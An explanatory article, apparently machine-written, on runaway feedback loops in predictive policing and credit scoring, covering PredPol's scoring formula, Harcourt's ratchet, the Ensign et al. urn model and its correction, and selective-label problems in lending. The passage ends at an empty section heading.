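# Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing and Credit Scoring

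## How patrols make crime records and loans make credit records

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts to decide where police officers go or whom they watch. Credit scoring uses them to decide who may borrow, and at what price. The policing forecasts are based on crimes that police have logged, and the credit forecasts on whether people repaid past debts. In both cases, the decisions affect what is recorded next. An officer sent to a street can log an offence that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and a bank that turns an applicant away does not find out whether she would have repaid. A system has a feedback loop when its decisions change the data used for its later decisions.

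A forecast may lead to the records that seem to confirm it. Police patrol where the most crimes are recorded, the patrols add more records, and the new records seem to justify the patrols. Whether this happens in practice depends on ordinary details, such as which crimes a department enters into the software and what a lender can find out about people it refused.

### What the policing software takes in and puts out

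Place-based predictive policing uses software to rank small areas by forecast crime and recommend where to patrol. It grew out of environmental criminology, which studies how places shape crime and has found that crime clusters in "hot spots". At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson dated the idea of forecasting hot spots by algorithm to around 2009. Many of the first programmes have since ended or changed, he noted, but this kind of forecasting is now part of everyday police systems.

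The best-known product came from PredPol, a company founded in 2012. CrimeSolutions, a website of the US Department of Justice, lists its four inputs as the date, time, location and type of each past crime. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large, unnamed American jurisdiction where the software divided the territory into squares of 500 by 500 feet and scored every square for every shift. The 24 highest-scoring squares in each district appeared on officers' maps as boxes to patrol. PredPol advised spending about six minutes per hour in the boxes. In this jurisdiction, officers went there between calls.

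The scoring formula is public, because Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, printed it. They borrowed it from seismology, where it describes earthquakes and their aftershocks. For box $n$ at time $t$, the expected rate of crime is

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

The term $\mu_n$ is the background rate, a constant for each box. The sum runs over every crime recorded in the box at an earlier time $t_i$. Each crime immediately adds a boost of $\theta\omega$, which then decays at a speed set by $\omega$. If $\omega$ were 0.1 per day, the boost would halve about once a week. The parameter $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off. The theory is that a burglar who has succeeded on a street tends to come back, or that others notice the same weak locks.

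The software estimates the background rate $\mu_n$ from the same crime records, over the previous 365 days, and not from features of the place itself such as poverty or street lighting. For each recorded crime, it estimates the probability that the crime belongs to the background and the probability that it is an aftershock. A single record can therefore raise a box's rank sharply for a while through the boost and slightly for a year through the background. Because of the background rate, the map changes slowly. In one Los Angeles division, Mohler and colleagues found that 97% of the boxes on a given day's map appeared again the next day, and 62% were still there after thirty days.

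Nothing in the formula represents the police. Mohler and colleagues remark that a run of aftershock crimes may die out by itself or because officers interrupt it, and that the interruption is "unaccounted for by the model". The box has one crime fewer if a patrol prevents a burglary and one more if a patrol finds an offence that no one would have reported, but the formula does not adjust for the patrol's presence in either case.

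### Reported and discovered incidents

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways a crime can enter police records. A reported incident is recorded because a victim or witness told the police, and a discovered incident is recorded because an officer was there to see it. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sent the officer. Ensign and colleagues add that PredPol forecasts where incidents of either kind will be recorded, not where crime will happen. Recorded crime is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about.

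Accounts differ on whether, and how much, PredPol used discovered incidents. Ensign and colleagues and CrimeSolutions both describe a mixture of reported and discovered incidents. Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that an early tool modelled on seismology used calls for service and incident data but not arrests. The types of crime that a department selects explain much of the disagreement. The Los Angeles trials used burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually discover and officers seldom witness. Jabri's jurisdiction used robbery, aggravated assault, vehicle theft, burglary from cars and calls about gunshots, and later added burglary of homes and businesses. A department that entered drug possession instead would give the software almost only discovered incidents, since drug possession has no victim to call the police. The same formula can therefore be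 part of a strong feedback loop in one city and a weak one in another.

Reported incidents are also a flawed measure of crime, because most victims of property crime do not report it. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) presents results from the US national survey that asks people directly about crimes they have suffered. Police heard of about 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes, and the share varied widely by type, with 75% for motor vehicle theft and 41% for burglary and trespassing. If two districts suffer equal numbers of burglaries and one reports them more readily, the software will rank that district higher. This error does not require a feedback loop, since it is present on the first day and would remain even if patrols had no effect on the records.

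### What a patrol does to the records

Patrols do have effects, however, and they pull in different directions.

Critics of predictive policing have mostly focused on discovery, in which officers sent to an area see crimes and record them. Patrols can also reduce the number of recorded crimes through deterrence, because would-be offenders see the officers and hold off. Ariel, Bland and Sutherland (2017), in *‘Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence’*, found both effects. They randomly assigned railway stations in south-west England to receive either extra patrols by uniformed, unarmed security guards or no change. Crimes reported by victims fell by 16% across the stations with extra patrols, while detections generated by the police rose by 49% at the spots the guards had been told to visit. The guards were not police officers, and the two figures cover different areas, but anyone who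 looked only at the detections would have concluded that crime at the stations was getting worse.

Deterrence also continues after a patrol leaves. *Testing hot-spots police patrols against no-treatment controls* reports a randomized trial on the London Underground, in which officers patrolled 57 of the 115 platforms with the most crime for fifteen minutes at a time, four times a day. Calls from the public fell by 21%, and 97% of the effect arose while no officer was present. Officers had never patrolled these platforms before, so the figure may be high for an ordinary street. Still, the result means that an analyst could not remove the influence of patrols from the data by deleting the hours when officers were present.

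If patrols deter crime, PredPol's forecasts should be less accurate when police act on them. In the Los Angeles division where Mohler and colleagues could make this comparison, the predicted boxes captured 4.7% of crimes (46 of 986) on days when officers did not receive them and 3.9% (38 of 981) on days when they did. They interpreted this as the expected decline, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

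Patrols may also change how often residents report crime. Some victims stay silent because they believe the police could not or would not help, and more officers nearby might change their minds. Levitt (1998), in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, estimated the effect in three ways from American data and found that each additional officer was associated with roughly five more reports a year of serious crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported. He calls the evidence "by no means overwhelming", and it concerns the size of whole police forces, not patrols on a particular block. Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, compared police records with a victim survey across 21 areas of England and Wales. The two sources gave similar estimates of the effect of extra police on property crime. Their estimates for violent crime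 differed, which suggests that police numbers affect how often violence is reported or recorded as well as how often it occurs.

A little algebra puts the three effects together. Let $C$ be the number of offences in a box, $r$ the share that residents report, and $d$ the share of the remainder that officers discover. The number of records is then

$$R = C\,[\,r + (1-r)\,d\,]$$

Deterrence lowers $C$, discovery raises $d$, and changes in reporting raise or lower $r$. As an invented example, suppose an unpatrolled box has 100 offences and residents report 40% of them, giving 40 records. Patrols then cut offences to 90, lift reporting to 42% and discover a tenth of the unreported offences. The box now yields 43 records, so recorded crime has risen even though crime has fallen by a tenth. Whether records rise or fall depends on $d$. For an offence that officers rarely discover, with $d$ at 1%,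 the same patrols would reduce the records to 38. Jabri's findings fit this pattern. Patrols prompted by the software reduced serious property and violent crime, but she found suggestive evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. She concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crime types go into the forecast.

### Files, scores and cut-offs

Credit bureaus are the lending counterpart of the police database. Three national bureaus in the United States, Experian, TransUnion and Equifax, keep files on more than 200 million people. According to *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, a file traditionally contains accounts opened and closed, balances, repayment habits, court judgments and bankruptcies. A credit score condenses the file into a three-digit number that indicates how likely the person is to repay. The company FICO makes the most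 widely used scoring models.

A lender then sets a cut-off. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual scheme, in which the lender approves an application if and only if the predicted probability of repayment reaches a fixed cut-off. A profit-seeking lender would set it at the break-even point. If a repaid loan earns $G$ and a defaulted loan loses $L$, lending breaks even when the probability of repayment equals $L/(G+L)$. For a loan that earns 100 dollars or loses 600, that is about 86%. Such a lender would refuse applicants with an 80% chance of repaying because such loans would lose money on average, even though four out of five of these applicants would have repaid in full.

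The lender never observes those four because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, which means that outcomes are visible only for the cases the decision-maker chose. Defaults expose the mistake when a model is too generous to some group of applicants, but if the model is too harsh and the lender refuses them all, the lender gets no repayment data that could reveal the error.

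### Three loops in lending

Selective labels create a loop in the lender's own model. The lender retrains the model on the loans it has made and uses the new model to decide the next approvals, so applicants like those it refused before remain absent from the data. The lender may still learn something about the people it refused if another lender approves them and their repayments later reach a credit bureau.

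A different loop involves the applicant's own credit file. Repaying a loan raises her score and defaulting lowers it, but if every lender refuses her, she adds no repayment history. She may be credit invisible, with no record at any national bureau, or have a thin file, with too little history to yield a reliable score. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since a score requires credit and credit usually requires a score, and it argues that lenders treat the more than 32 million American adults without a score much as they treat known bad risks. Some people can start a credit history anyway. Students get starter cards, people with savings can put down a deposit equal to their credit limit, and a relative can add someone to an established account. People without these options often turn to fringe lenders, whose loans don't require a score but don't help build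 one either, even when repaid perfectly. A thin file also affects the applicant's chances at other banks, unlike a gap in one lender's training data.

The remaining loop acts on the borrower's finances. A lender that predicts a high risk of default may grant the loan at a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (2020) uses this as a leading example of what it calls performative predictions, which influence the outcome they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out a partial technical solution, in which a model predicts default at each possible interest rate instead of a single risk for the person. Refusing the loan may also do harm. Landlords, utilities and some employers look at credit scores, so a missing or low score can raise a person's costs or keep her from getting a job, which makes it harder for her to repay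 anyone. These effects are plausible, but both papers offer the interest-rate case as an illustration and do not measure how much a high rate increases defaults.

### Distorted data, changed worlds

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by what a decision alters: who applies, what a person is really like, which features the system measures, how the outcome turns out, or which cases enter the training data. For policing and lending, the most important distinction is between loops that distort only the data and loops that change the world the data describe. Patrols' discovery of crimes and changes in reporting distort only the data. So do missing repayment outcomes and thin files, at least until a thin file leads to a costlier loan. Deterrence changes the world, as does an interest rate that pushes a borrower into default.

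Distorted data and changed outcomes call for different tests. If a decision has distorted only the data, an independent measurement such as a victim survey can expose the error. If the decision has changed the outcome itself, the borrower marked as risky really does default, and comparing forecasts with outcomes will show that the forecast was accurate. No record of what happened can show whether she would have defaulted on cheaper terms. Deterrence causes the opposite problem. If police respond to a burglary forecast by sending a patrol that prevents the burglary, the forecast will look like a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar medical case, in which a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital and the patient's doctors therefore take steps to prevent it.

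Feedback loops also differ in whether their error stops growing. Suppose each round carries over $g$ times the previous round's error and adds a fresh error $b$. If $g$ is below one, the loop is bounded and the total error settles at $b/(1-g)$, which is twice the original distortion when $g$ is one half. If $g$ is one or more, the loop runs away, and the error grows until it meets some physical limit, such as every patrol going to the same district. Ensign and colleagues model patrols as draws from an urn of coloured balls. They derive a runaway loop when discovered incidents are the only data, and a limited error when residents' reports count too.

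Pagan and colleagues stress that a self-reinforcing loop can level off instead of running away, and that a system can settle stably at a wrong value. For example, a bank that wrongly believes a group of applicants to be poor risks, and refuses all of them, receives no new data about the group, so its estimate stays wrong without getting worse.

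## A mathematical model of the policing loop

The worry that police records reinforce the decisions that produced them is older than the forecasting software. Bernard Harcourt, a law professor, set it out in the early 2000s using only arithmetic. He was writing about how police choose whom to search, but his argument shares its central step with later models of patrols, in which police use what they found last year to decide where to direct this year's effort.

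### Harcourt's ratchet

Harcourt (2007), in *Against Prediction*, argues that profiling has a "ratchet effect", a widening gap between the people who offend and the people police catch. Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* retells his example. In a city of a million residents, 200,000 belong to a minority. An offence that police find by searching, such as carrying drugs, involves 8% of the minority and 6% of the majority. If police search 10,000 people at random, they catch 160 minority and 480 majority offenders. The minority then makes up 25% of those caught, which is also its share of all offenders. If police instead search 4,000 minority and 6,000 majority residents, they catch 320 minority and 360 majority offenders. The total catch grows by only 6%, but the minority's share of it rises to 47%.

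This distortion compounds if police treat the 47% as the minority's true share of offenders and divide the next year's searches in the same proportion. The ratio of minority to majority arrests then grows by a third every year (8 divided by 6), which raises the minority's share of arrests to 54% and then 61%, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

An earlier article by Harcourt (2003), *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, follows a similar process for five years in an imaginary city the size of New York. The city has two million young men, a quarter of them from a minority. At the start, 4.95% of the minority men and 2.02% of the others are offenders, so the minority accounts for 45% of offenders. Police make 150,000 stops a year and match that share by making 45% of them stops of minority men. The minority's higher offending rate then counts twice, once in setting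 its share of stops and again in how many of those stops catch an offender, so minority men make up 66.8% of new prisoners. Police use this percentage to divide the next year's stops.

| Year | Minority share of stops | Minority share of new prisoners | Minority men offending at year's end | Majority men offending at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 66.8% | 4.65% | 2.06% |
| 2 | 66.8% | 82.0% | 4.09% | 2.14% |
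| 3 | 82.0% | 89.7% | 3.46% | 2.25% |
| 4 | 89.7% | 93.0% | 2.90% | 2.38% |
| 5 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 2.46% | 2.52% |

The last two columns change because Harcourt included an effect that works against his conclusion. Each additional minority man imprisoned leaves one fewer offender at large in that group, while majority offenders whom police no longer stop remain free. By the end of the fifth year, minority men offend slightly less than the others and make up about a quarter of all offenders, yet they are 94% of new prisoners. In a sixth year under the same rules, their share of new prisoners would fall only to about 94.1%. Arrests do eventually shift with the change in offending, but very slowly, because police now stop hardly anyone outside the minority group.

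In *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, Margalioth (2008) objected to two assumptions. The first is that the extra searches deter nobody. The second is that police shift their searches gradually toward the higher-offending group, which Margalioth considered an obvious logical mistake, because police who want to catch as many offenders as possible should search only that group from the first day. Harcourt replied to this and two other reviews in *A Reader's Companion to Against Prediction* (2008), but his 2003 article had already addressed both points. There he concedes that members of the targeted group may offend less and members of the neglected group more, but he bets that this effect is small where crime is plentiful and police are few. He also imagines a critic who would have police fix the split of searches once and never update it, and he asks which year's figures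 they should use. *Against Prediction* gives a partial answer, which is that police would need the "natural offending rate" and can measure it only while they search at random.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

Ensign and colleagues applied the argument to areas of a city instead of groups of people, and they added chance. Their model has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer visits one area, and if she discovers an incident there, she logs it. The next day she chooses an area at random, with the odds set by the number of incidents on record in each.

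An urn with balls of two colours behaves in the same way. Each ball stands for one record. Drawing an A-coloured ball sends the officer to area A, where she discovers a crime with probability $\lambda_A$. She then puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if she discovered a crime. Area B works the same way, with probability $\lambda_B$. The model favours the software by assuming that an officer discovers crime at exactly the true rate wherever she goes. Ensign and colleagues define the aim as giving each area the same percentage of the patrols as it has of the crime.

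Let $x$ be A's share of the balls and $N$ the total number. A new A ball arrives with probability $x\lambda_A$ and raises the share by $(1-x)/(N+1)$. A new B ball arrives with probability $(1-x)\lambda_B$ and lowers it by $x/(N+1)$. The average change in a day is therefore

$$\frac{x(1-x)(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)}{N+1}$$

Most of what follows comes out of this expression.

### Equal crime: the starting records decide

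If the two areas have the same crime rate, the average change is zero whatever $x$ is, so the share does not tend to move towards the correct value of one half or away from it.

Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first two discoveries are both in A with probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$, both in B with probability $\tfrac13$, and one in each with probability $\tfrac13$. Every possible split is equally likely, and this stays true however many balls are added. The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. For an urn that starts with $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls, a known theorem shows that the long-run share is a random draw from the Beta distribution with parameters $n_A$ and $n_B$, whose density is proportional to $x^{n_A-1}(1-x)^{n_B-1}$. The crime rate does not appear in this density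 and affects only how long the process takes.

The mean of this distribution is $n_A/(n_A+n_B)$, the share on the first day, and its spread is smaller when the starting records are larger. Police had recorded 609 and 379 past drug incidents in two Oakland districts that Ensign and colleagues use later. If drug crime in the two were in fact equal, the first district would permanently receive about 62% of the patrols, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Choosing the district each day by a fair coin toss would have revealed that the rates were equal. When crime rates are equal, the loop preserves the error in the old records but does not on average enlarge it, so it is not a runaway loop.

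### Unequal crime: one area takes everything

If $\lambda_B$ is larger than $\lambda_A$, the average change in A's share is negative at every value of $x$ between 0 and 1, so the share can't settle before it reaches zero. Ensign and colleagues prove this with a general result on urns by the mathematician Henrik Renlund. When a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, the long-run share of patrols going to B is 100% with probability one, although the correct share is 52.4%. The starting records don't change this outcome. Even if an area began with 99% of the records, its share of patrols would eventually fall to zero if its crime rate were slightly lower.

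The theorem leaves open how long this takes. Records from A arrive at a rate proportional to $\lambda_A$ times A's existing records, and likewise for B. Ignoring chance,

$$\frac{dA}{dB}=\frac{\lambda_A A}{\lambda_B B},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A=A_0\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)^{\lambda_A/\lambda_B}$$

If the urn starts with 500 records for each area, and the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, A's share falls to the correct level when the urn holds about 2,700 records, and then keeps falling. The fall is slow. By the time B has a million records, A has about 501,000, still a third of the total. One officer making one visit a day would need nearly 39,000 years to collect that many. For A's share to fall to a tenth, B would need more than 15 trillion records. A's share falls much faster when the difference in crime is larger. If B had twice as much crime as A, A's share would be down to 10%,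 against a correct 33%, once the urn held about 45,000 records.

PredPol, however, trains only on recent records, so an urn that keeps every ball models it poorly. Ensign and colleagues account for this by removing each ball with a probability of 1% a day, which makes the feedback loop run much faster. In the basic urn, each new record has less effect as the total grows. Removing old records stops the total from growing, so the loop doesn't slow down. The ratio of A's records to B's then shrinks by a constant fraction each day, roughly the daily removal rate multiplied by the relative difference in crime.

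In the 10% and 11% case, police making 95 visits a day find about ten incidents. If the urn also discards 1% of its thousand records each day, or about ten, A's share falls to a third in about two years. At the same pace of patrolling, an urn that kept every record would take about 400 years. Harcourt's percentages move so quickly partly because his imaginary police allocated each year's stops using only the previous year's prison admissions, and partly because his two groups began much further apart. In this model, a department that shortened its training window to keep its forecasts current would speed up the loop.

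### Adding what residents report

Each day, both areas now gain incidents reported by residents, and the area the officer visits also gains incidents the officer discovers. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight $w_d$ and reported incidents a weight $w_r$, where $w_d + w_r = 1$. They assume that residents, like officers, produce records in proportion to true crime.

Write $s=\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$ for A's true share of crime. A's share of the records then moves in the direction of

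$$w_d(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)\,x(1-x)\;+\;w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)(s-x)$$

The left-hand term is the same loop as before, with a different weight. The right-hand term comes from the reports and pulls the share back towards the true value, more strongly the further away the share is. The share settles where the two terms cancel.

For their worked case Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in Oakland that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had prepared for an earlier simulation of PredPol. The district with the most recorded drug incidents has an estimated 3.69 a day, and the runner-up 2.82, so the first should receive 56.7% of the patrols. With equal weights the balance condition becomes

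$$0.435x^2+2.82x-1.845=0$$

The only solution between 0 and 1 is $x=0.599$, so the first district gets 59.9% of the patrols. This is an error of about three percentage points, and it does not grow. Without any reports, the first district would get all the patrols. With rates of 10% and 11%, equal weights reduce the second area's share from 100% to 53.6%, about one point above the correct figure.

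So giving reports any weight makes the runaway loop bounded, but the bound may be loose. Solving the same equation for other weights gives the following long-run shares for the first Oakland district.

| Weight on reported incidents | Share of patrols in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 1% | 96.9% |
| 0% | 100% |

A forecast of burglaries, which police mostly learn of from victims, belongs near the top of this table. A forecast of drug possession belongs at the bottom, where a bounded loop differs little in practice from a runaway one. Ensign and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that feedback distorts the result unless police practically ignore discovered incidents or the areas have similar crime rates, and that forecasts are worth having precisely when the rates differ. The algebra supports their claim that there is an error,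 but in the equal-weight Oakland case the error is small.

### Throwing records away

The urn model goes wrong because it counts discovered incidents without adjusting for how often police patrol each area. If crime is the same in A and B, but A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, then 90% of discovered incidents will come from A. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often police patrol the area. In this example, they would discard an incident from A 90% of the time and an incident from B 10% of the time.

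In the urn, an officer who has discovered a crime draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is the other colour. The probability of adding an A record is now $x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x)$, and the probability of adding a B record is $(1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$. Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, so new records arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A:\lambda_B$ whatever the current split of patrols. These records move A's share of the urn towards its true share, whether it starts too high or too low, so the urn converges on the true ratio.

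This method is related to an older one from survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of 1952. A surveyor who samples some people with a higher probability than others can correct for the imbalance by weighting each answer by one over that person's chance of selection. For patrols, an incident discovered in A would count $1/x$ times. A visit to A happens with probability $x$ and finds a crime with probability $\lambda_A$, so the average daily contribution is $x \times \lambda_A \times 1/x=\lambda_A$, which does not depend on the patrol share. Discarding records has the same effect on the ratio but wastes data. With patrols split 90 to 10, the second-ball rule keeps only 18% of the discoveries. However, a department can apply it by filtering the software's input, without modifying the software itself.

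Reported incidents do not need thinning, because they do not depend on where the officer went. If a department thins only the discovered incidents, both kinds arrive in the true ratio and the urn converges correctly. For mixed data, Ensign and colleagues also count reports from the area the officer did not visit at full weight instead of $w_r$. That step would remove the loop by itself, because the day's additions would then average $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ wherever she went. Combined with thinning, it slightly over-corrects. In the Oakland case with equal weights, the urn would settle at about 55.2%, 1.5 percentage points below the true figure.

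### The simulations

Ensign and colleagues ran the urn 1,000 times over 1,000 simulated days, with 1% forgetting, starting from the Oakland police's actual record counts. They compared the district with the most drug records to two others: the runner-up, and a randomly chosen district with only 7 recorded incidents but an estimated 2.36 a day. When only discovered incidents counted, patrols converged on the top district in both comparisons. When reported and discovered incidents had equal weight, the top district's share of patrols settled closer to the correct value but was still wrong. With the correction, its share appeared to converge on the correct value, 56.7% in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second.

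They also report similar results without forgetting. Patrols must still shift toward the first district in that case, but more slowly. By the growth formula, an urn without forgetting would send only about 70% of patrols there on day 1,000 of the comparison with the runner-up, against more than 90% with forgetting.

Ensign and colleagues tested PredPol itself using Lum and Isaac's implementation of the published formula. Each simulated day, the program trained on the previous 180 days and produced a forecast for each of two districts, and a weighted coin flip determined which district the police visited. They simulated a year of this 300 times. With discovered incidents only, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not converge on the correct value. Filtering the incidents made the shares fluctuate around that value, though with considerable noise. When they added reported incidents,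 PredPol still seemed to them susceptible to runaway feedback, and the filter again appeared to repair it. A single year is too short to distinguish a runaway loop from a bounded one with a large error, so these runs are better evidence that the filter helps than that the error would have kept growing.

None of this tests the model against real patrols. The simulated officers discover crime at rates the programmers chose, and the simulations check only whether the software recovers those rates.

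### Where the assumptions matter

**Deterrence.** The urn model assumes that patrols don't affect crime rates. If sending every patrol to an area cuts its crime by some fraction, and partial patrolling cuts it proportionately less, the all-or-nothing result holds only if the higher-crime area still has more crime to discover with every patrol than the other area has with none. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the result fails if full patrolling cuts crime by just over 9%. For the two Oakland districts, the cut would have to be almost 24%. The British railway trials found reductions of 16% and 21%, which would fall between these two thresholds if they carried over to streets.

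Stopping the runaway does not produce the correct allocation of patrols, though. With a cut of 20% in the first case, the urn settles with 71% of patrols in the second area, where police find the same amount of crime per visit in both areas. Harcourt explains in his book that economists who defend profiling expect the same equalization, because extra searches reduce the targeted group's offending until it matches everyone else's.

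The model assumes that residents report crime, and officers notice it, in proportion to its true frequency. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and warn that their solution might fail without it. In a variation on the Oakland case where residents of the second district report crime only half as readily as those of the first, the thinned-out urn with equal weights sends 69% of patrols to the first district, where 56.7% would be right. That error is about four times the one the loop caused in the original equal-weight example. The correction cannot fix it, because it removes only the effect of where officers went. If officers notice street dealing but overlook fraud, the correction will recover only the ratio of noticed street dealing between the districts.

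Ensign and colleagues expect their two-area solution to generalize to many regions, with possible technical difficulties because the probabilities become very small. The Horvitz–Thompson weights generalize, but the second-ball rule, taken literally, works only for two areas. It keeps a discovered incident with probability one minus the area's patrol share, which is proportional to one over that share only when there are two areas. If three areas have crime rates in the ratio 3:2:1, they should receive 50%, 33% and 17% of patrols, but under the second-ball rule they end up with 60%, 40% and none. A department with many areas would have to keep each discovered incident with a probability inversely proportional to the area's patrol share.

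It would also have to patrol everywhere at least sometimes. The urn's officer chooses at random, so each area always has some chance of a visit. The maps in Jabri's jurisdiction showed officers only the highest-scoring boxes. If officers never visit the other boxes, they discover nothing there, and there are no records to reweight. The correction works only because the coin toss leaves some randomness in the patrols, so Harcourt's remark about random searches applies here too.

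Matching patrols to each area's share of crime is a choice. Ensign and colleagues defend it in a footnote, arguing that if there were exactly enough officers to stop all crime, this allocation would do so. A department that wanted to discover as many crimes as possible, facing rates of 10% and 11%, should instead send every patrol to the second area, as the urn model eventually does by itself. Margalioth's complaint about Harcourt's police therefore applies to the urn too, since its only fault for this purpose is that it takes so long. The gain would be tiny, with 11 discoveries per hundred visits instead of about 10.5 under the proportional split, and residents of the second area would bear all of the policing.

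If the purpose is to prevent crime, neither rule is necessarily right. Shalizi (2007), in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, explains Harcourt's argument that police who concentrate on a minority must ease off on the majority, so total crime rises if the majority responds more strongly to the change. Shalizi accepts the proof but adds that nobody knew how strongly crime responds to policing. Peter Moskos, who reviewed the book for the *American Journal of Sociology*, doubts that offenders calculate how to respond to policing at all, since a drug supplier who loses couriers to the police can send more. The best allocation of patrols depends on these responses, and counts of past incidents do not measure them, even after the correction.

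## Mathematical models of the lending loop

A lender with a fixed cut-off never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so mistaken refusals last much longer than mistaken approvals. The urn model differs because its officer might visit either area.

### Why mistaken refusals last

Suppose a lender earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default, so it breaks even when 90% of borrowers repay. One group of applicants would repay 93% of loans, so lending to them would earn an average of 30 dollars per loan. The lender doesn't know the group's repayment rate, so it makes 20 loans to estimate it. Three borrowers default, which suggests a rate of 85%, and the lender stops lending to the group. Without new loans, it gets no data that could correct the estimate.

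Ordinary bad luck can make a lender wrongly give up on a group. A group that repays at 93% will produce three or more defaults in 20 loans about 16% of the time. An estimate from so few loans has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the data don't come close to ruling out a 93% repayment rate. With a trial of 200 loans, the lender would wrongly give up only about 4% of the time.

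The lender loses an average of 30 dollars per loan to a group that repays at 87%. If only one of the first 20 borrowers defaults, the estimated repayment rate is 95% and the lender keeps lending. If later borrowers default at the true rate of 13%, the estimate falls below 90% after roughly 34 more loans, and the lender stops, having lost about 1,000 dollars on them. Such a group passes the 20-loan trial about half the time, so over-optimism is the more common mistake at the start, but the lender's losses correct it.

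Both cases are examples of learning under selective labels. Let $\hat p$ be the lender's estimate for a group, $p$ the true repayment rate and $c$ the cut-off. While $\hat p \ge c$, the lender makes loans and $\hat p$ moves towards $p$. Once $\hat p < c$, the lender makes no loans and $\hat p$ stops changing. If $p$ is above the cut-off, the estimate can therefore settle at $p$ or get stuck below $c$. If $p$ is below the cut-off, the estimate eventually drops below $c$ too and the lender correctly stops lending, so the only wrong decisions that can last are refusals.

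*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that the problem can persist even as new data keeps arriving, because the model collects too few examples of the kinds of people it wrongly refuses. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) finds the same problem in hiring and calls it perpetual underestimation. After an initial sampling phase, firms may never again hire from one group, although the groups are equally skilled. The chance of this does not shrink as firms make more decisions, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions. For the lender above, a 16% chance of forgoing 30 dollars is an expected loss of about 5 dollars on every applicant from the group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, attributes the problem to short-sighted firms, which consider only their next hire and so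 have no reason to accept a loss now for information about later candidates.

### When retraining makes the error larger

In the 20-loan example, the error stays at eight percentage points. It can be larger when a lender scores everyone with a single model, because each approved loan also changes the model's predictions for the people the lender refuses.

Retraining on fresh data can converge even when predictions are performative, meaning that they influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proved this for cases where people respond only mildly to changes in the model. Retraining then leads to a stable model, which is the best fit to the population that it produces. The proof assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studied the case where the lender sees only the outcomes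 of approved applicants.

In their counterexample, 90% of applicants have $x=-1$, the rest have $x=1$, and all of them would repay. The model has one parameter $\theta$, between 0 and some maximum $B$. It gives each applicant the score $\theta x$, converts that into a probability of repayment, and approves anyone whose score is at least zero. If $\theta$ starts at 0.1, the model predicts a 47.5% chance of repayment for applicants with $x=-1$ and refuses them. The lender then retrains on the approved applicants, who all have $x=1$ and all repay, so the best fit is the largest $\theta$ allowed. With $B=5$, a single round of retraining lowers the predicted chance for the refused applicants to 0.7%. If the lender had trained on everyone's outcomes, the best fit would have been $\theta=0$, which approves everyone.

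Since $B$ can be any number, retraining on approved loans can produce a model arbitrarily far from the right one, even though nobody in the example reacts to the predictions. The example is contrived because the model has to give the two types opposite scores. The data contain nothing about the refused type, so a more flexible model could fit the approved loans equally well with many different predictions for that type. Its actual prediction would depend on how its designers built it.

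The paper's remedy replaces each refused applicant's missing outcome with a range. The lender sets a lowest and highest plausible probability of repayment and trains against the worse case. The main theorem assumes that retraining would converge if the lender saw all the outcomes, with each round multiplying the distance to the stable model by at most $\eta<1$. If the ranges are correct and one round of the robust method differs from one round with full data by at most $\kappa$, the robust method eventually stays within $\kappa/(1-\eta)$ of the stable model. This bound has the same form as the limit $b/(1-g)$ for a bounded loop. The bound on $\kappa$ shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people and as the ranges narrow. The theorem does not guarantee that the robust method itself converges, and a stable model need not be the best possible one.

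Over 400 rounds of a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants each, the ranges narrowed to an average width of about eight percentage points. The robust method ended closer to the stable model than every alternative that Valdrighi and colleagues tried, including retraining on approved loans alone. The lender can narrow the ranges only if it knows how quickly repayment changes between similar applicants, which it can't learn from approved loans when the cut-off is strict. Valdrighi and colleagues treated this rate as known in the main runs, and in a further version they estimated it from a small set of applicants approved at random.

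### Loans that change the borrower's score

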